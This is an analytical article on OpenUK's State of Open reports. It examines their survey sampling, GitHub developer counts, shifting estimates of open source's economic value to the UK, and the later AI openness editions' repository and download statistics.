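# OpenUK's State of Open reports on open source and open AI in the UK

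## What are the State of Open reports, and who makes them?

State of Open is a series of reports on open source software and open AI in the United Kingdom. OpenUK, a non-profit company that represents the business of open technology, has published it since March 2021. The early editions reported the number of open source developers in Britain, survey results on how much open source software British organisations use, and an estimate of the software's monetary value. AI took up a growing part of the series from July 2023 and has taken up most of it since 2025.

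Open source software has a licence that lets anyone use, change and share its source code. Phase Two of OpenUK's *State of Open* (2023) defines the term formally by using the list of licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that sets standards. The term is hard to apply to AI because an AI model is more than its code. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine its output), whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. OpenUK uses "AI openness" more broadly to mean the degree to which a developer shares the parts of a system. In economics, gross value added (GVA) is the value of what a firm or sector produces minus the value of the goods and services it uses up in production. The total for the whole economy is close to GDP.

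### OpenUK, its sponsors and its researchers

OpenUK was founded in 2018, according to *Open source contributes 'between £10.5bn to £43.15bn' to UK economy* (National Technology News, 2021). It is a company limited by guarantee, a common legal form for British non-profits, and has no shareholders. Its chief executive, Amanda Brock, is a lawyer who spent five years as general counsel of Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system. OpenUK describes its purpose as "UK leadership and global collaboration in Open Technology", which it pursues through community events, legal and policy work, and training. In 2025 it soft-launched an international sister body, OpenHQ, according to *AI Openness Report* (Lwin, 2026), the press release for the July 2026 edition.

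OpenUK, which describes itself as "not a pay to play organisation", names sponsorship, donations and grants as its income. It does not rely on membership fees. In the first report, OpenUK (2021) listed Arm, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Red Hat among its own sponsors, and GitHub, SUSE and Open Invention Network as sponsors of that phase. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs the largest code-hosting site; SUSE sells Linux-based software; Open Invention Network is a patent pool that protects Linux. Five years later, OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) lists Arm, Google, Microsoft and Red Hat as general sponsors, along with GitHub and Linaro. Huawei is no longer listed.

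"Our research is independent," OpenUK (2026) wrote in the newsletter that launched the July 2026 edition. In the 2023 report, it wrote more specifically that donors and sponsors "do not approve or disprove" of the content. That may well be accurate about editorial control, but it would not make the work disinterested. Most of the sponsors build on open source, sell it or host it, and OpenUK exists to promote it. When OpenUK introduced the series in 2021, it said the reports would "seek to demonstrate" the UK's "exceptional leadership" in open source, as well as its uptake and value, so OpenUK had settled the direction of the findings before the survey went out.

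Some companies have ties to OpenUK that go beyond sponsorship. GitHub pays OpenUK and also supplies the account figures for OpenUK's best-known ranking. Civo, a cloud company, sponsored Phase Two of the 2023 report and was then the case study in Phase Three. OpenUK also partnered with Meta on the July 2023 launch of Llama 2, an open-weight model, and the July 2026 edition begins its history with that launch. Meta is not a general sponsor, but OpenUK is still assessing an event in which OpenUK itself took part.

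Jennifer Barth, an ethnographer with an Oxford doctorate in geography, has led the research since the first phase. She runs OpenUK's outside research partner and is also OpenUK's Chief Research Officer, and she leads the work "in partnership with" Brock. Her firm appears as Smoothmedia in 2021 and as Symmetry in later editions, and by April 2026 Symmetry had become part of a company called FSP. Arrangements like this are common in industry research, but they mean that the partner's involvement should not count as an external check.

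### The editions

OpenUK usually publishes each year's report in separate parts, which it calls phases. *State of Open* (2021) came out in three phases, while *State of Open* (2022) had only a "Phase One". OpenUK stopped using the title "State of Open: The UK in..." after 2024, but it includes its 2025 AI reports in its list of State of Open reports. As of June 2026, the latest report on that list was from November 2025. The 2026 titles below continue the same work.

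| Date | Edition | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2021, Phase One | Literature review, first money estimate |
| July 2021 | 2021, Phase Two: UK Adoption | First survey |
| October 2021 | 2021, Phase Three: The Value of Open | Economic value |
| July 2022 | 2022, Phase One: The Open Source Journey | Second survey, case studies |
| March or April 2023 | 2023, Phase One: A Year in Review | Scene-setting, GitHub accounts |
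| July 2023 | 2023, Phase Two, Part 1: The Economics of Open Source Software | Third survey, GVA |
| July 2023 | 2023, Phase Two, Part 2: AI Openness | AI |
| November 2023 | 2023, Phase Three: Skills or Bust | Contributors and skills |
| 2024 | 2024, Phase One: AI and Open Innovation | AI |
| 2024 | 2024, Phase Two: The Open Manifesto | Policy |
| November 2024 | 2024, Phase Three: Open Source and Market Shaping | Public procurement |
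| December 2024 | 2024, Phase Four: AI Openness, End of Year Update | AI |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit: AI Openness Report | AI |
| July 2025 | AI Openness update: From Agentic to Public Good | AI |
| August and November 2025 | The Road to the Indian Impact Summit (two reports) | AI |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit 2026: AI Openness Report | AI |
| April 2026 | Open Source Skills Report 2026 | Contributors and skills |
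| July 2026 | AI Openness: 3 Years on From Llama 2 | AI |

OpenUK has not always kept to its publication plans. Its page for 2023, *State of Open* (2023), listed "Skills or Bust" for 6 September, but Alsop (2023), in *OpenUK launches "Skills or Bust" report*, covered the launch on 23 November. The same page announced a fourth phase, on sustainability and green software, for the COP28 climate conference late that year. OpenUK's list contains no such report, so it seems never to have come out.

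In April 2026, OpenUK (2026) promised a new UK edition, "State of Open Source in the UK", for the summer and a survey for May. The survey was ready in July. It is the first to cover AI and to accept answers from anywhere in the world, and OpenUK designed it with a new partner, The PSC, as "Economists in Residence". Respondents answer questions about their role as one of eight kinds of "actor", from user to creator. OpenUK's *Annual Open Source Survey 2026* (2026) page gives 5 October 2026 as the date for "State of Open The UK in 2026", with an economic analysis of the answers. Whether the report appeared that day is unconfirmed.

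### The annual survey

Almost everything the series reports about how British organisations use open source comes from OpenUK's own questionnaire. The first ran online and anonymously from 17 May to 13 June 2021 and drew 273 responses. OpenUK called the method "random sampling". In statistics, that means drawing names by chance from a list of the whole population, here all UK organisations, and then pursuing responses from those selected. Brock's introduction to the same report suggests a looser method, since she tells readers who missed the survey that "there is always next year". By 2023 OpenUK was using a better term, "proximity sampling", which means that it distributes the questionnaire through its own networks. In the July 2026 newsletter, for example, Brock asks subscribers to give half an hour and to pass the link to colleagues and friends.

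The 2023 survey received 339 responses, of which OpenUK used 244 from the UK. (It says 16% of respondents, or about 54 people, were from abroad, which leaves some 40 of the discarded responses unexplained.) Technology and communications employed 39.4% of the UK respondents, far more than that sector's share of British businesses, and another 17% worked in scientific and consulting roles. 81% said they make their code publicly available, which also suggests an unusual group, since most British organisations write no software to publish. OpenUK acknowledges in its methodology that the sampling method "is not representative of the UK economy".

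The series first became known for its figure on open source adoption. In 2021 OpenUK announced on its website that "97% Of UK Organisations Use Open Source technologies". Brock's introduction gives the figure as 97% of "surveyed respondents", and only this narrower wording follows from the data. Roughly 265 of the 273 people who answered reported using at least one kind of open source technology.

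Who answered the survey is a bigger problem than the sample size, since a true random sample of 273 would estimate a share this high to within about two percentage points. Someone at a firm that has never knowingly used open source has little reason to spend half an hour on a questionnaire from an open source association, and may never see the link. OpenUK also defined "use" broadly. It counted programming languages (86% of respondents), tools (84%), GitHub or other public code repositories (83%), operating systems (80%) and databases (78%), so a company with one developer writing Python would qualify. GitHub itself is a commercial service, not open source software. By this definition, the true share among all British organisations could easily be very high, since open source code runs inside phones, web servers and most commercial software, but the survey cannot establish it. On the more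 demanding question of whether the organisation runs open source software internally, 89% said yes, but the same doubt about who answered applies.

Comparisons between years are even less reliable. In 2023 only 6% of respondents said that they did not use open source software, which implies 94% adoption, but the three-point difference is not good evidence of a decline. Over one year the share with an open source programme office, a unit that sets an organisation's rules for open source, rose from 11% to 23%. OpenUK acknowledged that this "could be due to the different composition of the sample". The survey gives a reasonably good picture of the people OpenUK already reaches, including what they use, what worries them (mostly maintenance and security) and whether they think the benefits exceed the costs, as 82% did in 2023.

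### Counting developers on GitHub

The second main source is GitHub. OpenUK uses two quite different counts from it to describe the size of the British open source community.

The larger one is the number of accounts, which GitHub supplies. An account is a registration, and its holder may be a student who signed up for one course, an employee who works only on private company code, or somebody who has not logged in for years. The early reports confused accounts with active developers. In 2021 OpenUK took a blogger's figure of 109,460 UK accounts in 2018, assumed that each belonged to an active developer, added 15% for growth and arrived at 126,000 "contributors", which it then used in its first money estimate. Two years later GitHub's own count of UK accounts was more than 3 million.

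The smaller count comes from Runa Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in open source companies. According to OpenUK's *Open Source Skills Report 2026* (2026), Runa's software collects every commit (a recorded change to the code) in repositories with more than 1,000 stars (roughly, users' bookmarks). It then uses Google Maps to help match the location in each contributor's GitHub profile to a country. The count probably understates the number of contributors, because it misses anyone who leaves the location blank or contributes only to less popular projects, but it is at least based on recorded contributions. The description doesn't mention checking whether the repositories have open source licences.

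| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,268,606 | 29 June 2023 | UK GitHub accounts, active or not |
| 31,800 | End of September 2023 | UK developers who had ever had a contribution accepted |
| 8,200 | Year to September 2023 | Those among the 31,800 who contributed in the past 12 months |
| 5.5 million | April 2026 | UK GitHub accounts, active or not |
| 38,325 | First quarter of 2026 | UK developers who had ever had a contribution accepted |

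"Skills or Bust", Phase Three of OpenUK's *State of Open* (2023), provides the 2023 contributor figures. They imply that about one in a hundred accounts has any recorded contribution, and about one in four hundred has one from the past year.

The 2026 figure of 38,325 developers has been misread as the number who contributed in a single quarter. The Stack, in *UK open-source contributions tick upward, but*, reported that they had contributed "over the past three months", and ITPro's *The UK is betting big on the power of open source AI* (2026) likewise has them contributing in the first quarter of 2026. OpenUK's executive summary invites this reading by describing developers "making at least one contribution", but its data chapter says that, as of that quarter, 38,325 developers "had made" at least one. OpenUK described the 31,800 in 2023 in almost the same words, and the numbers fit a running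 total, which stood at 35,806 a year before the 2026 count and grew by about 2,500 in each of the past two years. If the journalists were right, more than four times as many people would have contributed in one quarter of 2026 as in a whole year to 2023. The 2026 figure is therefore comparable with the 31,800, and comparing it with the 8,200 would wrongly suggest a boom.

OpenUK's contributor count is a running total that includes people who contributed once and left, so it can hardly fall. The 7% annual growth that OpenUK reports therefore measures how quickly new contributors arrive, not how many earlier ones are still active. The counts of heavy contributors are a somewhat better guide to continued activity. The number of people with 1,000 or more commits rose from 654 in late 2022 to 1,043 in early 2026. OpenUK describes this increase as "nearly doubling" in its summary and, correctly,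 as "nearly 60%" in the data chapter.

The claim that the UK is first in Europe for open source rests mainly on its number of accounts. Britain had 3.27 million in June 2023, compared with 2.8 million in Germany and 2.2 million in France. Brock cited the number of accounts again in April 2026 when she called the UK "Europe's longstanding number one in open source". Germany has more people who have contributed code, with 49,077 to Britain's 38,325 by Runa's count. Germany's population is about a fifth larger, which explains most of the gap. The British total is also growing more slowly than the totals of the six other countries for which OpenUK has data.

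## How did the reports calculate what open source is worth to the UK?

OpenUK's first estimate of open source's monetary value to the UK started from the same count of GitHub accounts behind the UK's ranking. Between March 2021 and July 2023, OpenUK published values from £3.63bn to £46.5bn, using a new method almost every time. The values differ partly because OpenUK changed what it was measuring and partly because some of its arithmetic is wrong.

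### March 2021: £29.52bn to £43.15bn

OpenUK took its method from a study that the think tank OpenForum Europe and the German research organisation Fraunhofer carried out for the European Commission. The study put the impact of open source on the EU economy in 2018 at €65bn to €95bn, and the number of EU contributors at 260,000 or more. OpenUK scaled the money by its own figure for UK contributors in 2019:

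126,000 ÷ 260,000 × £60.9bn = £29.5bn

126,000 ÷ 260,000 × £89.05bn = £43.2bn

The 126,000 is the blogger's count of UK GitHub accounts with 15% added for growth. But the 260,000 is an estimate of the number of European people who contribute, equal to 8% of employees in computer programming. OpenUK therefore divided British accounts by European contributors, which inflates the British share.

The blog that supplied the UK count put Europe at about 490,000 accounts. OpenUK attributed the gap between that figure and 260,000 to Brexit, but removing all 109,460 British accounts still leaves about 380,000. If the 490,000 excludes the UK, using account counts for both the UK and Europe gives a value of roughly £14bn to £20bn for 2018, or £16bn to £23bn for 2019 after adding OpenUK's 15% growth. If it includes the UK, the ranges are £18bn to £26bn for 2018 and £20bn to £29bn for 2019. The highest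 of these figures only just reaches the bottom of OpenUK's range.

A smaller problem is that the exchange rate is inconsistent. The top of the range, £43.15bn, requires €95bn to equal £89.05bn, or about 94p to the euro, but in the same passage OpenUK also converts €95bn to £84.15bn, or about 89p. Using 89p throughout gives a range of £27.9bn to £40.8bn.

The method would be flawed even with correct inputs, because the Commission's range is not a sum of what individual contributors produced. In its October report, OpenUK (2021) described the study as macroeconomic modelling that starts from contributor numbers and uses general indicators of economic activity, such as research spending. It noted a risk, acknowledged in the study, that the way the data were aggregated had led to over- or underestimation. It also objected that such indicators reflect much activity unrelated to open source. Despite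 these problems, OpenUK's method divides the result by 260,000, which implies that each contributor is worth €250,000 to €365,000 a year to the economy. The method would therefore show no gain for a country with many users and no contributors, even though much of the benefit of open source goes to the people who use it. A British company running Linux, for example, gains the same whether the code was written in Leeds or Helsinki.

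The result also depends almost entirely on which count of developers the formula uses. OpenUK later reported that GitHub had 2.8 million UK accounts by 2022. Using that number in the same formula, with the EU figures unchanged, gives £656bn to £959bn, at least a quarter of British GDP. Using the 8,200 people who contributed in the year to September 2023 instead gives £1.9bn to £2.8bn. Brock has since called the number of accounts a "fallible" measure of developers.

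OpenUK published two lower estimates for 2019 alongside its headline figure. One started from the roughly 585,000 people who worked in the UK software industry. OpenUK assumed that 9.2% of them contributed to open source (the EU's 8% multiplied by 1.15), which gives 53,820 contributors and a value of £10.5bn to £18.44bn. The £10.5bn seems to be a mistake, because it matches the 44,720 contributors that OpenUK estimated for 2018, while 53,820 would give £12.6bn. OpenUK called its count of 53,820 "extremely conservative", but Runa Capital later found that only 31,800 UK developers had ever had a contribution accepted.

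The other estimate is based on GDP rather than contributors. British GDP was 17.9% of the EU's in 2018, so OpenUK took that share of the Commission's range and added 5.2% for a year's growth in the technology sector, which gave £11.47bn to £16.74bn. This is the most defensible of the three estimates, since the benefits of using software should grow roughly with the size of an economy. However, it uses no data on open source in Britain and assumes that the UK matches the EU average, so it cannot support any claim that the UK leads.

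These alternatives got less attention than the top figure. National Technology News gave the full range from £10.5bn to £43.15bn in its headline, but TechRadar's *Open source software is more important to the UK than ever* put the value at "around £43.15 billion". By July 2021, in OpenUK's second report of the year, Brock was calling "up to £43.1bn per annum" the "accepted value", though the passage names nobody outside OpenUK who had accepted it.

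### October 2021: £15.7bn and £46.5bn

For its third report of 2021, OpenUK planned a better method of calculation. Its survey asked organisations for their revenue band and the share of revenue that came from open source. OpenUK meant to scale up the answers using government data on the number of British firms of each size. The plan failed because 82 respondents would not give their revenue, and about a third did not know how much of it came from open source.

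OpenUK fell back on a much simpler calculation. It multiplied £24.9bn, a market research firm's figure for the value of UK software development in 2020, by 63%, the share of surveyed organisations that contribute to open source. The result is £15.7bn, which OpenUK describes as "direct cost savings".

It is hard to see how it could be that. If contributing firms are of average size, 63% of the industry's revenue is the revenue of the firms that contribute. It would equal their savings only if each firm saved as much as it earned. A company that fixed one bug in a public project counts in full, and a company that runs entirely on open source but contributes nothing does not count at all. The percentage does not match the industry either, since it covers organisations of every kind. Among technology, media and communications respondents, OpenUK had found that 78% contribute, which would raise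 the result to £19.4bn. (The July report also gives the overall share as 65%, not 63%, but that changes the total by only £0.5bn.)

OpenUK thought the £15.7bn looked "quite accurate" because it fell within the GDP-based range, which it had updated to £11.39bn to £16.63bn for 2020. This agreement is weak evidence, since the GDP-based range estimates an effect on the whole economy, while the £15.7bn is a share of one industry's revenue. If the comparison is a valid check, it is also evidence against the £29.52bn to £43.15bn that OpenUK had put forward in March.

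To get from £15.7bn to £46.5bn, OpenUK added money values for collaboration, skills and code quality. It says only that it drew these from the base value and the survey question about benefits. The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct from the percentages that OpenUK had published in July:

| Benefit | Respondents naming it | Share × £15.7bn (recalculated) | OpenUK's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 72% | £11.3bn | £11.3bn |
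| Skills development | 64% | £10.0bn | £10bn |
| Quality of code | 61% | £9.6bn | £9.5bn |
| Community building | 53% | £8.3bn | Not included |
| Security | 52% | £8.2bn | Not included |

The match is too close to be chance. OpenUK valued each benefit by multiplying £15.7bn by the proportion of people who named it, but that proportion doesn't measure the size of the benefit. The total also depends on how many benefits are added. It would have been £63bn if OpenUK had included community building and security, which were in the same question. Even at £46.5bn, the supposed value is nearly twice the revenue of the industry from which OpenUK derived it.

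Barth's team acknowledged much of this. They call £46.5bn "a very tentative estimate", warn that the benefits overlap and so may involve double counting, and urge caution because the sample was small. They also describe the respondents as untypical of British business. The press release, OpenUK's *Open Source Software contributed an estimated £46.5bn to UK business in 2020* (2021), leaves out all of these warnings. It keeps the word "potential" for the three additions, but its headline presents a potential total as money already contributed.

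### Investment: £4.87bn to £5.65bn, then up to £3.63bn

In 2022 OpenUK switched from estimating what open source is worth to estimating how much organisations put into it. It combined the time staff spend on open source with the money organisations invest, taking account of their size, and arrived at £4.87bn to £5.65bn for 2021. OpenUK points out that statisticians value the software firms write for their own use in much the same way. This method has the clearest economic meaning of all those OpenUK has used, although it doesn't measure what the investment produces.

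The calculations are weakened by their survey data. The 2022 survey had almost 250 participants, according to OpenUK. Of the 244 UK respondents in 2023, only 103 gave usable answers to all the questions that the 2023 calculation needed. That number excludes people who answered "none" to one of those questions. Leaving out organisations that put in nothing raises the average, so the estimate for the whole economy would be too high unless OpenUK added them back before scaling up.

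OpenUK put investment for 2022 at "up to £3.63 billion", which it called not too far from the lower end of the previous estimate, although it is 25% below that. OpenUK blames a bad year for the economy, with rising interest rates, the September mini-budget and almost no growth in the technology sector. That could be right, but a fall of this size could just as easily come from a change in who answered. The 2022 figure is also an upper limit and the earlier one is a range, so comparing them cannot show a change. Together, the two estimates support little more than the conclusion that investment was in the low billions.

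In the same survey, 44% of respondents expected to invest more over the next 12 months. They did not say how much more, so OpenUK assumed that each would raise spending by the sample's average investment, and calculated that this would add £225.2m to £326.6m. The press release, *State of Open UK Phase 2 Economy Research* (Lwin, 2023), described this as up to £326.6m "planned".

### July 2023: £13.59bn, or 27% of the tech sector

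OpenUK's best-known economic figure, £13.59bn, came from the 2023 survey. OpenUK took a government estimate of the GVA of the UK's IT, software and computer services industry in 2022, £50.71bn, and multiplied it by the average share of revenue that technology and professional firms in the survey attributed to open source, about 27%. Brock's introduction wrongly presents the 27% as the result of comparing £13.59bn with the size of the sector.

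Open source can account for different shares of a firm's revenue and its GVA, because GVA excludes the cost of goods and services the firm buys in. Suppose a company earns £200,000 from supporting open source databases, using its own staff, and £800,000 from reselling laptops that cost it £700,000. Open source brings in 20% of its revenue but two-thirds of its value added, so the revenue share understates open source's contribution. The revenue share overstates it for a company that hosts open source software and passes most of the proceeds to a cloud provider. The survey does not show which kind of firm is more common.

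OpenUK also doesn't mention weighting the average by company size. Without it, a two-person consultancy that makes its living from open source counts as much as a company with 10,000 staff. Large companies produce much of the sector's GVA, so their percentages should count most.

The 27% comes from a small subsample of at most about 138 people. Of the 244 UK respondents, about 96 worked in technology and communications and about 42 in scientific and consulting fields, and some of them may have skipped the revenue question. Including the second group also makes the subsample a poorer match for the industry whose GVA OpenUK used, since many scientific and consulting firms do not sell software.

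The 27% is also hard to reconcile with OpenUK's finding, in the same report, that open source brought in 11% of revenue on average across all respondents. If 138 of 244 people averaged 27%, the overall average would be at least 15%, even if everybody else had answered zero. Either the two averages come from different sets of answers or one of them is wrong. Applying 11% to the same £50.71bn would give £5.6bn.

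OpenUK also used the 11% to estimate a "gross return of 22%" on open source spending. Respondents spent 9% of revenue on open source and earned 11% from it, and the difference of two points is 22% of nine. Both percentages are rounded, so the unrounded figure could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. OpenUK warns against applying the result to open source businesses in general, because its sample had many large companies.

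In its methodology, OpenUK also acknowledges that its confidence in the GVA figure is "medium-low" because of the sampling method. But Lwin's press release announced without qualification that open source "contributes £13.59 billion GVA to UK economy". UKTN (2023) reported £50.71bn as the contribution of "the tech sector as a whole", following OpenUK's own usage, although the figure covers only one industry and leaves out, for example, telecoms.

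The survey supports a much narrower claim, that technology and professional firms close to OpenUK said about a quarter of their revenue came from open source. This is useful to know and may even be close to the true share for the industry, but converting it into pounds adds no information. The estimate also leaves out what banks, hospitals and shops gain by using the software, which is probably much of the value.

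### Why the figures do not form a series

| Year valued | Estimate | How OpenUK calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £29.52bn–£43.15bn | EU impact, scaled by UK accounts over EU contributors |
| 2019 | £10.5bn–£18.44bn | EU impact, scaled by estimated UK contributors |
| 2019 | £11.47bn–£16.74bn | EU impact, scaled by GDP, plus growth |
| 2020 | £11.39bn–£16.63bn | The GDP-based range for 2019, less 0.7% |
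| 2020 | £15.7bn | Software revenue × share of firms contributing |
| 2020 | £46.5bn | £15.7bn plus three shares of itself |
| 2021 | £4.87bn–£5.65bn | Staff time and money invested |
| 2022 | Up to £3.63bn | Staff time and money invested |
| 2022 | £13.59bn | Industry GVA × average share of revenue |

OpenUK's estimate of what open source was worth to the UK fell by 71% in two years, from £46.5bn for 2020, because OpenUK had stopped adding up benefits and started estimating a share of one industry's output. OpenUK says that gaps in the data on developers, their wages and their contributions are a "significant obstacle" to a meaningful time series, but it was encouraged that different assumptions gave results of "similar magnitude" for 2019 and 2020. That is a fair description of the lower estimates, which mostly fall between £10bn and £19bn, but three of them start from the Commission's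 range, and the two headline figures are far higher.

OpenUK defends its calculations mainly by arguing that ordinary statistics cannot measure the value of open source. National accounts record software that a firm buys, or writes and owns, but OpenUK says they leave out open source because nobody qualifies as its economic owner. In OpenUK's first report, the economist Will Page similarly argued that statisticians may miss the value of anything people do not pay for. A firm that replaces a paid database with a free one may work just as well as before, but its database no longer appears in the figures.

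This is a good reason to look for other measures and to expect the true value to exceed what the national accounts record, but it isn't evidence for any particular number. Nor does it support the £13.59bn figure, which is calculated as part of the GVA already in those accounts.

Economists' direct estimates of the value of free software depend heavily on what they choose to measure. *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, estimated what it would cost to replace the world's widely used open source code if it did not exist. Writing it all once would cost about $4.15bn. If every firm that uses it had to write its own copy, the cost would be about $8.8tn, some 2,000 times as much. Both figures are clearly defined, but they are worldwide, so they can't be used to confirm or refute OpenUK's. OpenUK never attempted the same calculation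 for Britain. Carlo Daffara, a researcher on open source economics whom OpenUK interviewed in 2021, thought replacement cost was too narrow a measure because it misses what people gain by building on existing code.

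## What do the AI editions measure and argue?

OpenUK published its first AI report on 13 July 2023, the same day as the £13.59bn estimate. It had planned only a short AI update in the economics report. But in March, OpenAI released GPT-4 and somebody leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with researchers. The leak gave independent developers a capable model to build on, and there was soon enough material for a separate report.

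Chris Yiu, Meta's director of policy, spoke at the launch, according to OpenUK's newsletter. Five days later, Meta released Llama 2 with OpenUK as a partner, and Lwin (2023) announced the AI report to the press the same day in *State of Open UK Phase 2 AI research*. There is no sign that Meta shaped the report, although the section on risk relies on an article by Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs.

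The 2023 report measures very little. OpenUK's survey had three questions on AI, and the clearest result was that 85% of respondents wanted developers to disclose the datasets used to train AI. In response to another question, 40% agreed that open source software could solve concerns about who owns AI, and 45% were neutral. Most of the rest of the report is essays and company profiles. Later editions keep this format and add policy updates, reviews of other organisations' reports and counts of software projects.

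### From "open source AI" to "AI openness"

OpenUK first meant to call the 2023 report "Open Source AI". Brock explained that, as the contributions came in, it became clear that open data, standards and hardware mattered as well as software, so OpenUK chose the broader term "AI openness". (In its 2026 history, OpenUK links the new title to a change of language around the Paris summit of February 2025, but the title was by then 19 months old.)

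The Open Source Initiative tried to settle what "open source AI" means with its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. A system qualifies only if its developer releases the weights, the training code and enough information about the data for someone to build a substantially similar system. OpenUK reported that by July 2026 five models had passed the Initiative's validation, and 25 organisations and 170 individuals had endorsed the definition. Llama, Mistral's models and DeepSeek's R1 do not meet the definition.

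OpenUK prefers to assess each component of a model separately. It describes a Radboud University index that marks 14 components as open, partially open or closed, and a Stanford index that scores developers on 100 indicators of transparency. This is far more informative than a single label. But OpenUK doesn't apply either index to the projects it counts, and it sets no minimum that a system must meet to count as open. Its AI Advisory Board was looser still, defining open source AI in OpenUK's December 2024 glossary as AI software "whose code is publicly available for anyone to use or modify", with no mention of weights or data.

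A threshold matters in law because the EU's AI Act exempts some "free and open-source" models from certain duties. OpenUK worries that companies will claim the exemption for models that do not deserve it, a practice known as open washing. But Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow who wrote for the December 2024 edition, argued that if regulators adopt a definition as strict as the Initiative's, few models will qualify and companies will have less reason to release anything.

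OpenUK consistently calls Llama 2 "open innovation" and never open source. Meta's licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate commercial licence, and it forbids using the model's output to improve other language models. The December 2024 edition gives the user threshold as 7 million, which would apply to many more companies. Mark Zuckerberg called the model open source, so OpenUK contradicted Meta, its own launch partner, in print. But "open innovation" is a generous label, because it has no criteria that a release could fail to meet.

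AutoGPT, the British project that OpenUK celebrates most, raises a similar problem. It is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Most of its code is open source, but in September 2024 the company behind it released its new platform under a licence that forbids using the code to compete with the company. OpenUK explained this clearly and still counts AutoGPT among the UK's top open AI projects.

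### Counting AI projects by country

The main statistic in the AI editions is the number of AI repositories on GitHub with at least 1,000 stars. Runa Capital, the venture firm behind the contributor figures, assigns each one to the country that its owner gives. In July 2026 OpenUK published two sets of country totals without explaining the difference:

| Country | June 2023 | June 2026 | Growth | Second 2026 total |
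|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Not given | 1,288 | About double | 1,131 |
| China | Not given | 777 | About double | 685 |
| UK | 83 | 184 | 122% | 161 |
| Germany | 95 | 147 | 55% | 125 |
| France | 45 | 97 | 116% | 85 |
| India | 29 | 77 | 166% | 67 |
| All repositories | 2,159 | 4,806 | 123% | Not given |

The growth rates are recalculated from OpenUK's counts. The ranking is the same in both sets, so the discrepancy barely weakens the claim that the UK is third. OpenUK also says the UK has 7.06% of the 2,279 repositories "attributed to national locations". But 2,279 is exactly the sum of the second totals for these six countries and Australia, so the percentage leaves out every other country.

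In the press release, Lwin said that the UK had "pipped Germany into 3rd place on AI Repo growth". The UK is third by number of repositories, not by growth, and India grew faster. The UK passed Germany because Germany's growth slowed. The UK's own total rose at almost exactly the same rate as the world's, so its share of all the repositories was 3.8% in both 2023 and 2026.

The UK had already edged ahead of Germany by 2025, according to Bridgwater (2025) in *OpenUK Public Good AI report 2025, good (could do better)*. In the edition he was covering, OpenUK's *AI Openness Update Report* (2025), the UK's total had grown by 19% since 2024, more slowly than those of India (38%), France (26%) and the US (23%).

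In the December 2024 edition, Brock wrote that France had become Europe's leader in "AI that is open" and noted that many people credited President Macron's policies. OpenUK's own repository count in the same edition does not support that claim, since it puts Germany first, the UK second and France third. Brock may have been thinking of models, where France was doing well.

OpenUK says that stars measure attention "rather than use, quality or production adoption". In its figures, a project called superpowers has 248,687 stars and 36 contributors, while LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, has 141,219 stars and 3,573 contributors. One of the most-starred British AI repositories is a course on language models, which counts for as much in the national total as software that thousands of companies run.

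The count also leaves out most of what people mean by open AI. Developers share models mainly on Hugging Face, which doesn't record developers' locations, and Chinese developers use GitHub less. A country could therefore lead the world in open models but still rank low in this table.

### Agents, downloads and companies

In July 2026, OpenUK based its argument for Britain on agents. It found 891 agent repositories with at least 1,000 stars (the threshold is 100 in the press release, apparently by mistake). About 40% had no stars a year earlier, and 37% did not exist. That is good evidence of a surge of interest, but nobody knows how many of these projects will still matter in a year.

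The agent repository counts are weaker evidence of British strength. Of the 591 agent repositories with a known location, 265 are American, 126 Chinese and 27 British. Among the six countries in the table above, the UK has 5.9% of the agent repositories and 7.1% of AI repositories in general. By this measure it is slightly weaker in agents, although Barth called its position "particularly strong in the agentic layer".

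Her case depends on two famous projects, AutoGPT and OpenClaw. OpenUK says OpenClaw was created in London and puts it at the top of its British list, with 382,103 stars. Yet it gives the total for all British agent repositories as 387,366 stars, of which AutoGPT alone has 185,433. The total therefore cannot include OpenClaw, so OpenUK counted it as British in the list but not in the total.

Downloads come closer to measuring use, but they don't show how many companies use a model. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small text-processing model with 253 million downloads. OpenUK explains that software often downloads such models automatically, every time a system restarts or somebody rebuilds it. One busy company can therefore generate thousands of downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for a year generates only one. Likes are also a poor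 guide to use. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, and DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same number of likes, but DeepSeek-R1 has about 15 times as many downloads.

The boldest claims about adoption come from OpenUK's July 2025 launch. Bridgwater, reporting on the launch, wrote that 20,000 companies "deploy AI that is open", and that the number of UK companies downloading open AI projects had tripled in a year. He did not say how either figure was calculated or whether the 20,000 companies are British. Both figures probably come from Scarf, which supplied OpenUK with download data for that edition and has Brock on one of its boards. If so, "deploy" is too strong, because a company may download a model, test it briefly and delete it. The number of companies downloading could also triple if Scarf began tracking more projects. At the launch, Brock said other reports showed businesses adopting open AI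 more slowly than closed AI.

OpenUK has put a value in pounds on open source software, but it appears never to have done so for open AI. That may change with the 2026 survey, in which OpenUK (2026) also aims to map the economic impact of open AI. For now it quotes other people's estimates. The OECD, for example, associates a 10% rise in global contributions to open source AI software with long-run GDP about 0.5% higher. That association is global and can't be converted into a figure for the UK.

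GitHub stars don't measure the size of the company behind a project. In December 2024, AutoGPT had more than 169,000 stars, and the company behind it had eight full-time employees and seven part-time contractors.

### The case for openness

Brock's main argument in 2023 was that power over AI would become concentrated if governments let it remain a proprietary "black box", just as copyright and patents had left essential software "in the hands of a few". The leak of LLaMA seemed to support her. Within about a month, volunteers had made the model run on modest hardware and trained it to follow instructions. A Google employee warned in an internal memo that "we have no moat".

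Three years later, there is better evidence that open models put pressure on prices. In July 2026, OpenUK cited an OECD finding that open-weight models reach about 90% of the performance of comparable closed models at release, for a fifth of the price. That month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that one independent ranking placed fourth in the world.

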